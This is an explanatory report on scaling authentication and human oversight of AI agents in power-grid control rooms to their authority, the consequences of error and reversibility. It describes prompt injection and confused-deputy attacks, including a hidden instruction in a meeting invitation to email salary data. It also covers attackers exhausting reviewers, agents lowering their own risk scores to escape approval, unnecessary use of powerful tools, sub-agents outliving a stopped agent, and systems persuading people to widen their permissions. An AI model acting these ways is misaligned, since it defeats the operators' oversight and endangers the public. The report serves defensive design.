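# Matching authentication and human oversight of AI systems to authority, consequence and reversibility in critical infrastructure

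## What do AI systems do in critical infrastructure, and what needs checking?

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, gas pipelines and railways. The companies that run these services, called operators, have relied on automatic control and forecasting software for decades. They are now adding newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), including large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. LLMs produce text in reply to text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI agents choose and carry out actions through software tools.

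AI systems in critical infrastructure do tasks ranging from summarising alarms to changing equipment settings, and these don't all need the same amount of checking. For each kind of action, someone has to decide how thoroughly to verify who is requesting it, whether to confirm the request over a separate channel, whether a person must approve it first, and who takes over when the answer is unclear. The right amount of checking depends on how much the AI system can do, how much harm an error could cause and whether anyone could undo it.

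### How a control room works

At an electrical substation, transformers lower the voltage of long-distance lines for use in nearby streets. Sensors measure voltage, current and temperature. A local controller, a small rugged computer, reads the sensors and operates the equipment by fixed rules. For example, if the voltage falls below its target, the controller moves a switch on the transformer one notch and then takes another reading, without any human involvement.

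A supervisory system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) oversees the local controllers. It collects readings from many sites, displays them in a control room and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. Operators watch the displays and send commands back through the system, for example to open a circuit breaker or raise a voltage target.

Control-room operators spend most of their day on scheduling and adjustment, and the work gets hard when something breaks. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck by Kroposki from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, describes how an experienced operator responds to an alarm. The operator recalls a similar case, tests the remembered remedy with a study or simulation, and then issues instructions. That works less well when alarms arrive in a flood, which Kroposki puts at 1,000 an hour,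 or roughly one every four seconds. Ordinary bad weather can set off a flood.

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, from the sensor to the control-room screen. Information technology (IT) runs email, payroll and customer billing. Operators separate the two with firewalls and a buffer network so that a virus in an email does not reach a circuit breaker. A careful design still lets readings pass from OT to the office for analysis without giving anyone there a path back in. The separation is rarely perfect, but it explains much of why different kinds of AI are used in OT and IT.

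### Where AI sits

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) maps the use of AI in critical infrastructure with the Purdue Model, a common way of sorting industrial computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

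| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move things, such as valves and switches | Supplies data for training prediction models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens for one process | Prediction models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
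| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stores of past readings | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | LLMs and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

The models used near the equipment are mostly prediction models. They take in measurements and output a number or a category, and engineers can compare their past outputs with what later happened. In a fictional example from CISA, a model warns of a generator failure 30 days ahead. LLMs are used mostly at the business levels, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from OT. They are harder to test. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An LLM can also produce a fluent but false statement, which is one reason CISA advises against using LLMs for safety decisions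 in OT.

CISA lists potential uses alongside established ones, so this map can't be used to count what utilities have installed. The levels describe where software usually runs, which doesn't limit what an agent can control. An agent on the business network with a working connection to SCADA can move equipment at level 0, whatever level its own server is on.

### How far adoption has gone

National Grid Partners (2025), the venture-capital arm of the electricity and gas company National Grid, polled 166 innovation leaders at utilities around the world in June and July 2025, and 96% called AI a strategic focus. Reports differ on how far their utilities had got with it. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that 42% planned targeted AI deployments within two years. The magazine POWER, describing what appears to be the same survey, gives 42% as the share still exploring or in the early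 stages of implementation. Innovation leaders are also more likely than their colleagues to call a new technology strategic.

A year later, National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) showed a move towards use. Among innovation leaders at US utilities, 78% said they were deploying or operationalizing at least one AI application to manage interconnection demand, the queue of data centres and other large customers waiting for a grid connection. Managing that queue is a planning task, far removed from operating circuit breakers. Rollout also remained slow, with 84% saying their organisations took more than a year to get a project from pilot to full deployment, up from 66% in 2024.

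*AI in Energy* (2026), by the consultancy BRG, covers uses closer to the control room. It surveyed 100 energy executives in autumn 2025, all of them already involved in their companies' AI work. Among the half in clean energy, 58% reported using AI in cybersecurity and 58% in operating and maintaining equipment. Grid management ranked last of nine functions at 38%, though it had the largest share planning to start, at 54%. I would not rely heavily on the 38% figure.

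 It stands for about 19 people, and BRG's definition of grid management includes load forecasting, which moves no equipment at all.

New York's utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and provide customer service, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). POWER also describes cameras that detect cracked poles and software that checks manually entered data. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives ERCOT's control-room operators recommendations in real time. Some systems do more than advise. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults.

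Language models and agents for grid operations are mostly at the trial stage. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools that combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows. The scenarios include choosing which lines to shut off during a wildfire and keeping power flowing through a hurricane. AZoM reports that the tests will take place in PNNL's own operations centre, and the partners have not yet announced any results. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", a project for local distribution networks that the US Department of Energy funded in July 2026.

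Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms. This is the boldest account of live use, but Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and gives no figures. The claim is plausible, though outsiders can do little to test it. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general knows the state's utilities use AI but says the extent is not public. New York's regulator ordered utilities in September 2026 to report their AI use twice a year. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not themselves reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

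### Four questions that people confuse

Suppose a utility's AI agent receives a request at two in the morning to switch a neighbourhood to a different power line. The request appears to come from the shift supervisor.

Authentication establishes that the sender of an instruction, whether a person, device or AI agent, is who or what it claims to be. An impostor with a stolen password or a cloned voice is trying to defeat this check. Authorization is the decision whether an authenticated party may take this action now; a real supervisor may still lack the right to order a particular switching operation. Whether the action is wise also needs checking, because a supervisor who is entitled to give the order may have forgotten that a repair crew is working on the line. If any of this is unclear, escalation passes the problem to someone with more authority or knowledge, on a set trigger and by a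 set deadline.

Passing one check should not count as passing another. A digital signature can prove that a command came from the utility's own agent, but not that the sensor reading behind it was correct. If the reading was faulty, a stronger login would not have helped. A control-room operator who checks only whether a switching plan makes technical sense may approve a sensible plan from an attacker. A message that fails an identity check can still be useful. If an anonymous caller reports a fallen wire, the utility should send someone to look, because the caller may well be right.

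Four terms describe different forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, the AI system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. A human in command decides whether to use the system and for what purposes, sets its limits and can withdraw it.

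CISA uses "human in the loop" more loosely, for arrangements that keep operators and engineers involved in decisions, so a policy document that uses the phrase does not necessarily require anyone to approve each action. These terms are also more useful when applied to actions rather than whole systems, because the same agent can write summaries unsupervised but need human sign-off before it operates a switch.

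### One utility, four actions

An invented electricity company illustrates the differences. It delivers power to a mid-sized city, and its control room has an LLM-based AI agent that can read alarms and measurements and use software tools to send commands to equipment. This is more advanced than most of the uses that utilities have made public.

Action A is summarising alarms. During a storm, the agent turns several hundred alarms into a short list of probable causes for the control-room operator. It changes no equipment, but a summary that omits the one alarm that matters can still mislead the operator. The step from summary to command can be small. Kroposki shows a prototype alarm assistant that gives the operator yes-or-no prompts, in which the same keystroke approves rerunning a simulation or changing the output of generators.

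Action B is adjusting a voltage setpoint, the target for a local controller, within a permitted band. The company's engineers allow any target between 118 and 124 volts on a nominal 120-volt supply, and software outside the agent rejects any other. Limits like these, which people set in advance and the AI system cannot change, form an operating envelope. The agent may act within this envelope without asking for approval.

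Action C is switching customers from one feeder to another. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to, typically, hundreds or thousands of customers. Neighbouring feeders often meet at switches that are normally open. Closing one switch and opening another moves a group of customers to the neighbouring feeder. Control-room operators do this to free a line for repair or to restore supply after a fault. The steps must be done in the right order, the receiving feeder must have enough spare capacity for the extra load, and nobody can be working on a line that is about to go live.

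Action D is changing the settings of a protection relay. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings match a fault, such as a short circuit. It acts in a fraction of a second, far faster than a control-room operator could, so the breaker can cut off the faulty section before it damages equipment or injures someone. Engineers choose the settings. For example, they might set the relay to open the breaker if the current stays above 600 amps for 0.3 seconds. They stagger the settings of neighbouring relays so that the one nearest the fault acts first and the blackout stays small. If the threshold is too low, the relay cuts off customers on a busy evening when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, a damaged line can stay live. Either error can go unnoticed for months, because a badly set relay behaves like a good one until the current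 falls between the wrong threshold and the right one.

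## Why should some actions be checked more than others?

The case for checking some actions more than others is that reviewers' time is limited, waiting for a reviewer can itself do harm, and some actions carry thousands of times more expected harm than others. If a utility required a control-room operator to approve everything its AI agent does, a half-volt adjustment would get the same treatment as a new relay setting. If these claims are all true, reviewers would spend most of their effort where there is little harm to prevent.

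### Limited attention and the cost of waiting

Companies that use AI agents rely heavily on people to catch mistakes. Of 86 deployed agent systems that Pan and colleagues studied, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But every review takes time that could go elsewhere. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who rechecks a reliable piece of code and so has less time for the fragile one.

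Agents can work faster than people can review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the result oversight saturation. Reviewers start to trust the output and approve it by reflex instead of forming their own view. Over time they may lose the skills to judge the work. This can go on unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through.

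Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, and 22% when only the riskiest 72% of actions were sent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a control room. But if real reviewers do miss more as they tire, extra review can make a system less safe.

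Delaying an action can also do harm. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose too high. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, devices that pull voltage down, and staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity and could not connect the rest in time, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and 24 seconds later Spain's AC lines to France and Morocco disconnected. The panel found several interacting causes, so faster switching alone might not have prevented the blackout. But a one-minute approval step would have been too slow to help in those 24 seconds. A ten-minute wait before switching a feeder for a planned repair, by contrast, usually does little harm.

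### Expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected harm of an action into three factors:

**Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity**

P stands for probability. A failure is a wrong output, such as a bad switching plan. The middle factor is the chance that the error gets past the surrounding people and safeguards and does harm. Severity is the average cost when harm occurs. The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and depends on who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it and how quickly someone would detect a failure. Srivastava and Sah score each of these and use the highest score, because one weak point is enough to let an error through.

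The formula assumes that harm happens only when a failed output is carried out, and that the failure rate does not depend on the automation level. Neither assumption is safe in a control room. An agent can cause harm by correctly carrying out a mistaken order. The failure rate can also change with automation, because engineers may test a fully automatic system more thoroughly, or the system may meet more unusual cases. A follow-up paper, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), removes the second assumption by estimating all three factors for one particular system configuration. It counts harm from correct behaviour and from misuse separately.

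Srivastava and Sah also ask how much oversight is worth paying for. They add the costs of running the automation and of human oversight to the expected loss, then look for the level of automation with the lowest total. At that level, a little more automation would save as much money as it added in expected loss. The best level is lower when harm is more severe, failures are more common, extra automation lets many more errors through, or oversight is cheaper.

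This is a mathematical result, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing it against real incidents to future work. The proof also assumes that the chance of harm rises at a steady or increasing rate as automation increases. Removing an approval gate, a point where a named human must approve an action, might instead make the chance jump and then level off. In that case, the balance point may not be the optimal level of automation.

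### An invented example

The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to two of the utility's actions, adjusting a voltage setpoint (B) and switching customers between feeders (C).

| | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 10,000 | 50 |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that a failure does harm | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Average cost of a harm | $2,000 | $5 million |
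| Expected yearly loss | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of reviewing every action at $20 | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss prevented if reviewers catch 70% of errors | $7,000 | $350,000 |

B actions cause harm five times a year and C actions once in ten years, yet C actions account for fifty times as much total loss. A utility that assigned reviewers by counting incidents would wrongly prioritize B actions. One B action carries $1 of expected harm, so a $20 review prevents 70 cents of loss, whereas one C action carries $10,000 of expected harm.

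Real reviewers may catch far fewer than 70% of errors, but the conclusion would still hold. Reviewing C would cover its cost even if the reviewer caught only one error in 500, while reviewing B would cost $200,000 and prevent only $10,000 of loss even if the reviewer caught every error. Without review, B is still checked against its operating envelope.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the rule that every action should be reviewed if its expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none should be otherwise. But when unreviewed errors affect later actions, reviewing only a share of actions can be cheapest. In one of the paper's examples, expected harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. B's expected harm is only a twentieth of the review cost, so by the same formula it should go unreviewed unless full autonomy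 made each action more than ten times as harmful.

A reviewer also has to be able to tell a good action from a bad one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers for review by multiplying the chance of an error by its seriousness and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with review limited to a fifth of the answers. Their method selected about 102 fixable errors, compared with about 43 when ranking by suspicion alone. The test involved no human reviewers and used the benchmark's rules to determine which errors were fixable.

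A control-room operator can see whether a feeder has spare capacity, but cannot tell by looking whether a relay setting (D), such as a 600-amp threshold, is right. Checking the setting takes a protection engineer and a study of the neighbouring relays. With a $20 glance, the operator might catch almost no errors, so the utility would need to pay for a better check.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared rules for choosing which actions to check, using simulated runs of 20 actions and the same amount of computing for each rule. When they ranked actions by the chance of failure alone, 14.75% of runs contained a seriously harmful error. Ranking by chance of failure times consequence reduced that to 5.82%. Their method, which also accounts for the resources each kind of check uses, had a rate of 7.02% with about 30% fewer human approvals. Ranking by consequence alone gave the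 lowest rate, 4.38%, but total harm was somewhat higher than when they ranked by chance of failure times consequence.

This supports using the formula to set priorities. It does not show how well the checks work, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures. The good result for consequence alone is useful in practice, since a utility often knows more about what an error could do than about how often errors occur.

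### Where averages mislead

Nobody knows the failure rate of a newly installed agent, and a single loss is not enough to estimate it. Srivastava and Sah infer a failure probability from their main case study, Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software deployment error. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and work backwards to a failure probability of about 98%. But their formula gives the average loss over many deployments, not the loss from one. A deployment with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing could have lost the same $440 million on the day it failed.

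An upper limit on a failure rate is safer to use than a single estimate. Srivastava gives the number of failure-free trials needed to set that limit with 95% confidence: 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. By the same method, showing that C fails less than 1 time in 200 takes 598 failure-free trials, or about 12 years at 50 switching operations a year. After one year without a failure, the utility could say only that C fails less than about 5.8% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, C's expected yearly loss could then be as high as $5.8 million.

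Even a range this wide can be enough to decide whether to review an action. Reviewing B would be worthwhile only if it failed at least about one time in seven, while reviewing C would be worthwhile even if it failed one time in 70,000. The trials do have to be independent and resemble real operation, so a hundred successful tests in calm weather are weak evidence of reliability in a storm.

Severity is harder to estimate, because rare disasters can dominate the average. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage records from five US utilities covering 6 to 17 years. They estimated costs from the hours customers spent without power and fitted a curve to the most expensive 5% or 10% of events. For three utilities the fitted curve has no finite average, and a fourth is on the borderline. Because real blackouts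 have a maximum size, Ahmad and Dobson also capped the cost at that of a total blackout lasting a month. Even with the cap, estimates of the average were so unstable that a usable one would require an impractical amount of data.

*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) says that the largest possible blackout is probably not in the records yet. On larger networks, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) found in *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk* that large blackouts carry more total risk than medium ones, despite being rarer. None of this work measured AI errors, but a switching error by an AI agent could set off the same kinds of outage.

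The utility's record could miss rare harms that would greatly raise C's $5 million average. If one harm in a hundred cost $500 million instead, the average would roughly double. But with one harm every ten years, the utility would see such a case only about once in a thousand years.

Stress cases help because they do not need an average. Planners describe a severe but plausible event and ask whether the utility could withstand it, without assigning it a probability. For C, the event could be a switching error on the hottest evening of the year, when the neighbouring feeder is already near its limit. Srivastava requires at least one stress case for every high-consequence harm, even when the expected loss is low.

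Stress cases should also cover errors that happen at the same time. A faulty model update could push B's voltage targets to the top of the band across the whole city at once. If each error costs the same as it would alone, clustering leaves the average yearly loss unchanged but makes the bad years worse. If the errors make each other more expensive, the $2,000 figure is also wrong.

US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) modelled the effect for customer-service agents in finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They calculated that the reserve needed to cover recoverable losses in 99% of cases was $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent when all 256 shared one underlying model. They chose the inputs for illustration.

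Safeguards can fail together. If one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%, the pair misses 2% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the second check also misses every error that the first one misses, the pair misses 10%, the same as the first check alone.

Attackers are the most serious problem for averages, because they can make every factor worse at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 3% of customer sessions came under attack, which made harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated loss was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

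An attacker who wanted to misuse C would wait for an evening when the receiving feeder was near capacity, so fifty uneventful switching operations would be poor evidence of safety. The attacker could also tire the reviewer with harmless requests. In one of Turan's simulations, a policy that sent most routine actions for review let a malicious action through 40% of the time when the attacker hid it among 50 harmless ones.

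Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a critical system will get in. Planners can then concentrate on what the attacker could do next.

### Minimum checks

Some protections should stay in place regardless of the calculation. Nagaraj and Lee show why allowing even a small probability of irreversible harm is a poor safeguard. A limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year. In their model, human review could not reduce that number below about 660. They conclude that the system's design should make irreversibly harmful actions impossible. For D, the utility could let the agent draft relay settings but give it no means of loading them onto a relay.

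Srivastava proposes rules that apply even when the average risk is low. Under them, an organisation judges how bad a harm could be before giving credit for any safeguards, so that a good safeguard does not become a reason to relax the rules around it. It treats missing evidence as unresolved rather than assuming it means the action is safe. It also reserves part of its monitoring effort for random audits, since otherwise it would learn little about the actions it had stopped checking.

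A hundred random audits of B a year, at $20 each, would cost only $2,000. If none found an error, the utility could be 95% confident that B failed less than about 4% of the time, even if auditors miss 30% of errors. That is well below the failure rate of one in seven, or about 14%, at which full review would become worth its cost.

Srivastava has not yet tested whether these rules improve decisions. Minimum checks can also overload reviewers. If every department adds a mandatory approval for the actions it worries about, the same tired reviewers in the control room will end up checking nearly everything again. The list of minimum checks therefore has to stay short, and software or equipment should enforce as much of it as possible.

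## How much authority does an AI system have?

An AI system's authority is everything it can cause to happen, whether through its own permissions, through other systems or because people follow its advice. A utility has to measure authority separately for each action, because the same agent can be free to change voltage targets but have no access to relays.

### Measuring authority action by action

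For each action, engineers can document which equipment or records the agent can change, within what limits, how often and for how long, and whether it can pass the work to another agent.

Voltage setpoints (B) show why a limit on the range is not enough. Even if each change within the 118-to-124-volt band were limited to half a volt, the agent could cross the whole band in 12 changes. That would take 12 minutes at one change a minute, or three hours at four an hour. A daily cap on the total number of changes also helps. The agent makes about 27 adjustments a day across the city, so a cap of 100 leaves room for busy days and stops a faulty update from moving hundreds of targets in one evening.

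The type of tool an AI system uses is a poor guide to its authority. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

### Nominal and effective authority

Nominal authority is what a system's permissions allow it to do directly. Effective authority is what it can actually bring about, including through people and other systems. Miller and Shapiro (2003) made this distinction for ordinary programs in *Paradigm Regained*, where they called the first "permission" and the second "authority". In their example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file, although a list of his permissions would not show it.

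An AI system can gain the same kind of hidden authority by giving advice. Suppose the agent cannot operate switches and only writes feeder-switching plans (C) for a control-room operator to carry out. It has no nominal authority over the feeders, but if operators nearly always follow its plans, its effective authority is close to that of an agent with direct control.

The useful measure is how often operators carry out bad plans, rather than how often they accept plans overall, because following a good plan does no harm. Normal work provides little evidence of this. With 50 plans a year and one error in 200, a bad plan turns up about once in four years. The utility could instead slip faulty plans into simulator exercises. If operators carried out 6 of 20, the agent could cause roughly 30% of the bad switching it could cause with direct control. Twenty plans is a small sample, so the true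 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and people who expect a test may be more alert than on a quiet night shift.

Other software can extend an agent's reach as well. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes agents that cannot access a resource themselves but can approve access for others. At the utility, an agent might have permission only to update work records. If the switching software reads those records to check that no crew is on a line, a wrong entry could let someone energise the line while people are working on it.

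Parisel proposes mapping this influence. Two agents are linked if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages, provided the link spans enough of the organisation to matter. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links. This is an upper limit, because an agent may be linked to another without being able to make it do anything. Parisel applies the method to an illustrative company, so it still needs a trial on a real one. But listing what an agent can write, and who or what relies on it, can be done on a whiteboard.

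### The confused deputy

Someone with few rights can sometimes get a system with many rights to act for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which that user had no right to change. The file was in the compiler's directory, so the compiler was able to overwrite it, and did.

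The compiler was using both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them separate. Hardy proposed requiring the user to give the compiler access to the output file instead of just its name. A user without access to the billing file could not then have given the compiler access to it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an AI agent as a confused deputy when it uses a resource that it is permitted to use but the user is not.

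At the utility, a contractor with permission to read outage reports could ask the agent to move customers to the neighbouring feeder so that a job can start early. If the software checks only the agent's permissions, it will allow the switching. It should also check whether the contractor has the authority to order the switching. According to Reid and colleagues, LLM-based agents are especially prone to this failure because developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

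The request can also come from a document. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of the confused deputy problem. A work order containing hidden instructions has no rights of its own, but an agent that follows them uses its own rights to do so. The possible damage therefore depends on the agent's authority at that moment, however crude the hidden text is.

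### How authority grows unnoticed

Authority often grows after the initial review. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, describes a scenario involving an agent that handles purchasing. Its owners give it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and check those permissions only when they install it. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step.

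A single check at the start goes out of date even without an attacker. A vendor may add a function to a tool the agent already uses, or the task may change halfway through. An approval that was right for the first step of a switching job may be wrong by the fiftieth, for example if a crew has since arrived.

An agent can also gain authority by borrowing a human account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an agent can act under a user's delegated authority or under its own identity. However, the access controls it meets were built for people and conventional services. If an engineer lends the agent a personal login, the agent gets every permission the engineer has accumulated, and the logs record its actions as the engineer's. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible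 human in all their systems.

Some agents create sub-agents to do parts of a task. A sub-agent that checks feeder capacity needs only to read measurements, but it may inherit the power to operate switches. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every step in the delegation chain carry cryptographic proof leading back to a human's grant of authority. That proof would show where the authority came from, but the utility would still have to narrow that authority at each step. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after the main agent is stopped. Withdrawing a permission therefore has to interrupt work already under way.

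Other machines may accept a value without checking which program wrote it. *MARS* (2026) gives an example from a factory controller, where several programs share a variable that determines where a workpiece goes next. A program that is not authorized to set the variable writes "discard", and the controller discards the workpiece because the value is valid. The same could happen with action B, since a target of 121 volts is within the band regardless of its source, so the utility needs to check both the value and its source.

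Agents may also use more of their authority than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three limited and three more powerful, and any one of them could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks.

Failures made this worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after one limited tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The test's infrastructure tasks, which had some of the highest rates, involve computer systems rather than power grids. Today's leading models are also newer than those tested. The pattern still matters for a control room, because tools and connections are most likely to fail in a storm, when the agent is busiest.

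### Where the permission check can sit

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how to authorize agents' actions. They argue that software should check permission each time an agent calls a tool, because no one can anticipate every later step when granting a broad login at the start of a job. They also compare six places to put this check.

| Where the check sits | What it can stop | What it can miss |
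|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | A call to the wrong tool or with forbidden values | Calls that take another route; the state of the equipment |
| In the software that coordinates the agent's steps | A step that does not fit the task or the steps before it | Anything outside that software |
| In a wrapper around each tool | Forbidden values, such as a 130-volt target | Hidden side effects of the tool |
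| At a gateway in front of the tools | A call without valid rights to a particular tool or object | The task behind the call, or the text that prompted it |
| Around the computer's files, network and programs | Access to anything outside the permitted area | Whether a permitted call serves the task |
| At the system that carries out the action, such as SCADA | A call without the necessary rights, even if it bypassed every earlier check | The person behind the agent's credential |

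A check close to the equipment is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and often receives only a valid credential and a command.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A check in the coordinating software can block the email without recognising the text as malicious, because the user asked only for a summary and the instruction came from untrusted text. An email gateway has only a valid login and an outside address to check, so without more information it must either block all outside email or let this message through. But if a sub-agent bypasses the coordinating software, only a check at the email service can stop the email.

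That is a good argument for using several checks, though Surapani and colleagues' analysis is theoretical and they did not test it by attacking a running system. They also found that no existing mechanism limits what an agent can learn by combining sources it is allowed to read separately. At the utility, feeder loads, crew schedules and switch locations might each be harmless, but together they could show an attacker when and where to strike.

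Surapani and colleagues recommend three risk levels:

- **Low risk:** For simple reading tasks, the agent carries a narrow credential and software logs what it does.
- **Medium risk:** The tool's server or gateway checks both the agent's rights and the user's before each operation.
- **High risk:** A person approves the specific action again. Examples are payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and putting new software into use.

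These examples come from office computing and don't fit a control room exactly. Summarising alarms (A) would count as low risk because it only involves reading, but a bad summary can send an operator to the wrong substation. Voltage adjustment (B) fits the medium level and feeder switching (C) the high level.

### Setting limits on authority

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. AI agents often have far more. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent can typically use all its tools, even those the task doesn't require. Permissions based on a job role can also be too broad for an agent. Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a logistics agent authorized to move parts between warehouses, which an attacker could use to send sensitive parts to an unmonitored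 loading dock.

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to the choice of tools, each use of a tool, the values it accepts, the data it returns and any delegation. For C, the switching tool could be available only during an approved job and usable only at the switching step. It would accept only the two named switches and return the loads on the two feeders without customer records. A sub-agent checking capacity could read those loads but not switch anything.

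Companies settled for giving employees permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An AI agent's task arrives as text, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that software can work out the permissions for each task as it is assigned. The agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. Surapani and colleagues warn that if a language model works out the permissions, a manipulated request could widen them. For routine work, utilities can avoid this risk by using templates that engineers approve in advance.

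Short-lived credentials limit how long authority lasts. If each of the 50 switching jobs a year comes with a 30-minute credential, the agent can operate switches for 25 hours a year instead of 8,760. An attacker who takes over the agent at a random moment will almost certainly be unable to switch anything. An attacker who can trigger a switching job can get around the time limit, so the credential should also name the switches it covers. If credentials expire very quickly, people who must keep renewing them may start granting blanket approval.

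Software outside the model should enforce these limits. An instruction such as "use the least powerful tool" makes misuse less likely but cannot rule it out. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran Yang and colleagues' tasks on eight models, with each tool's privilege level stated in its description. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the main effect was that agents tried the limited tools before switching to a powerful one.

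The agent must also not be able to decide when it needs approval. If a person must approve any action with a risk score above 7, an agent that calculates the score could avoid review by scoring a feeder switch at 6, whether through error or manipulation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that system designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, and that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to their logs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that a highly capable system might persuade poorly informed people to give it more permissions. A utility could guard against that by sending requests for more permissions to someone who is not working with the agent on the task.

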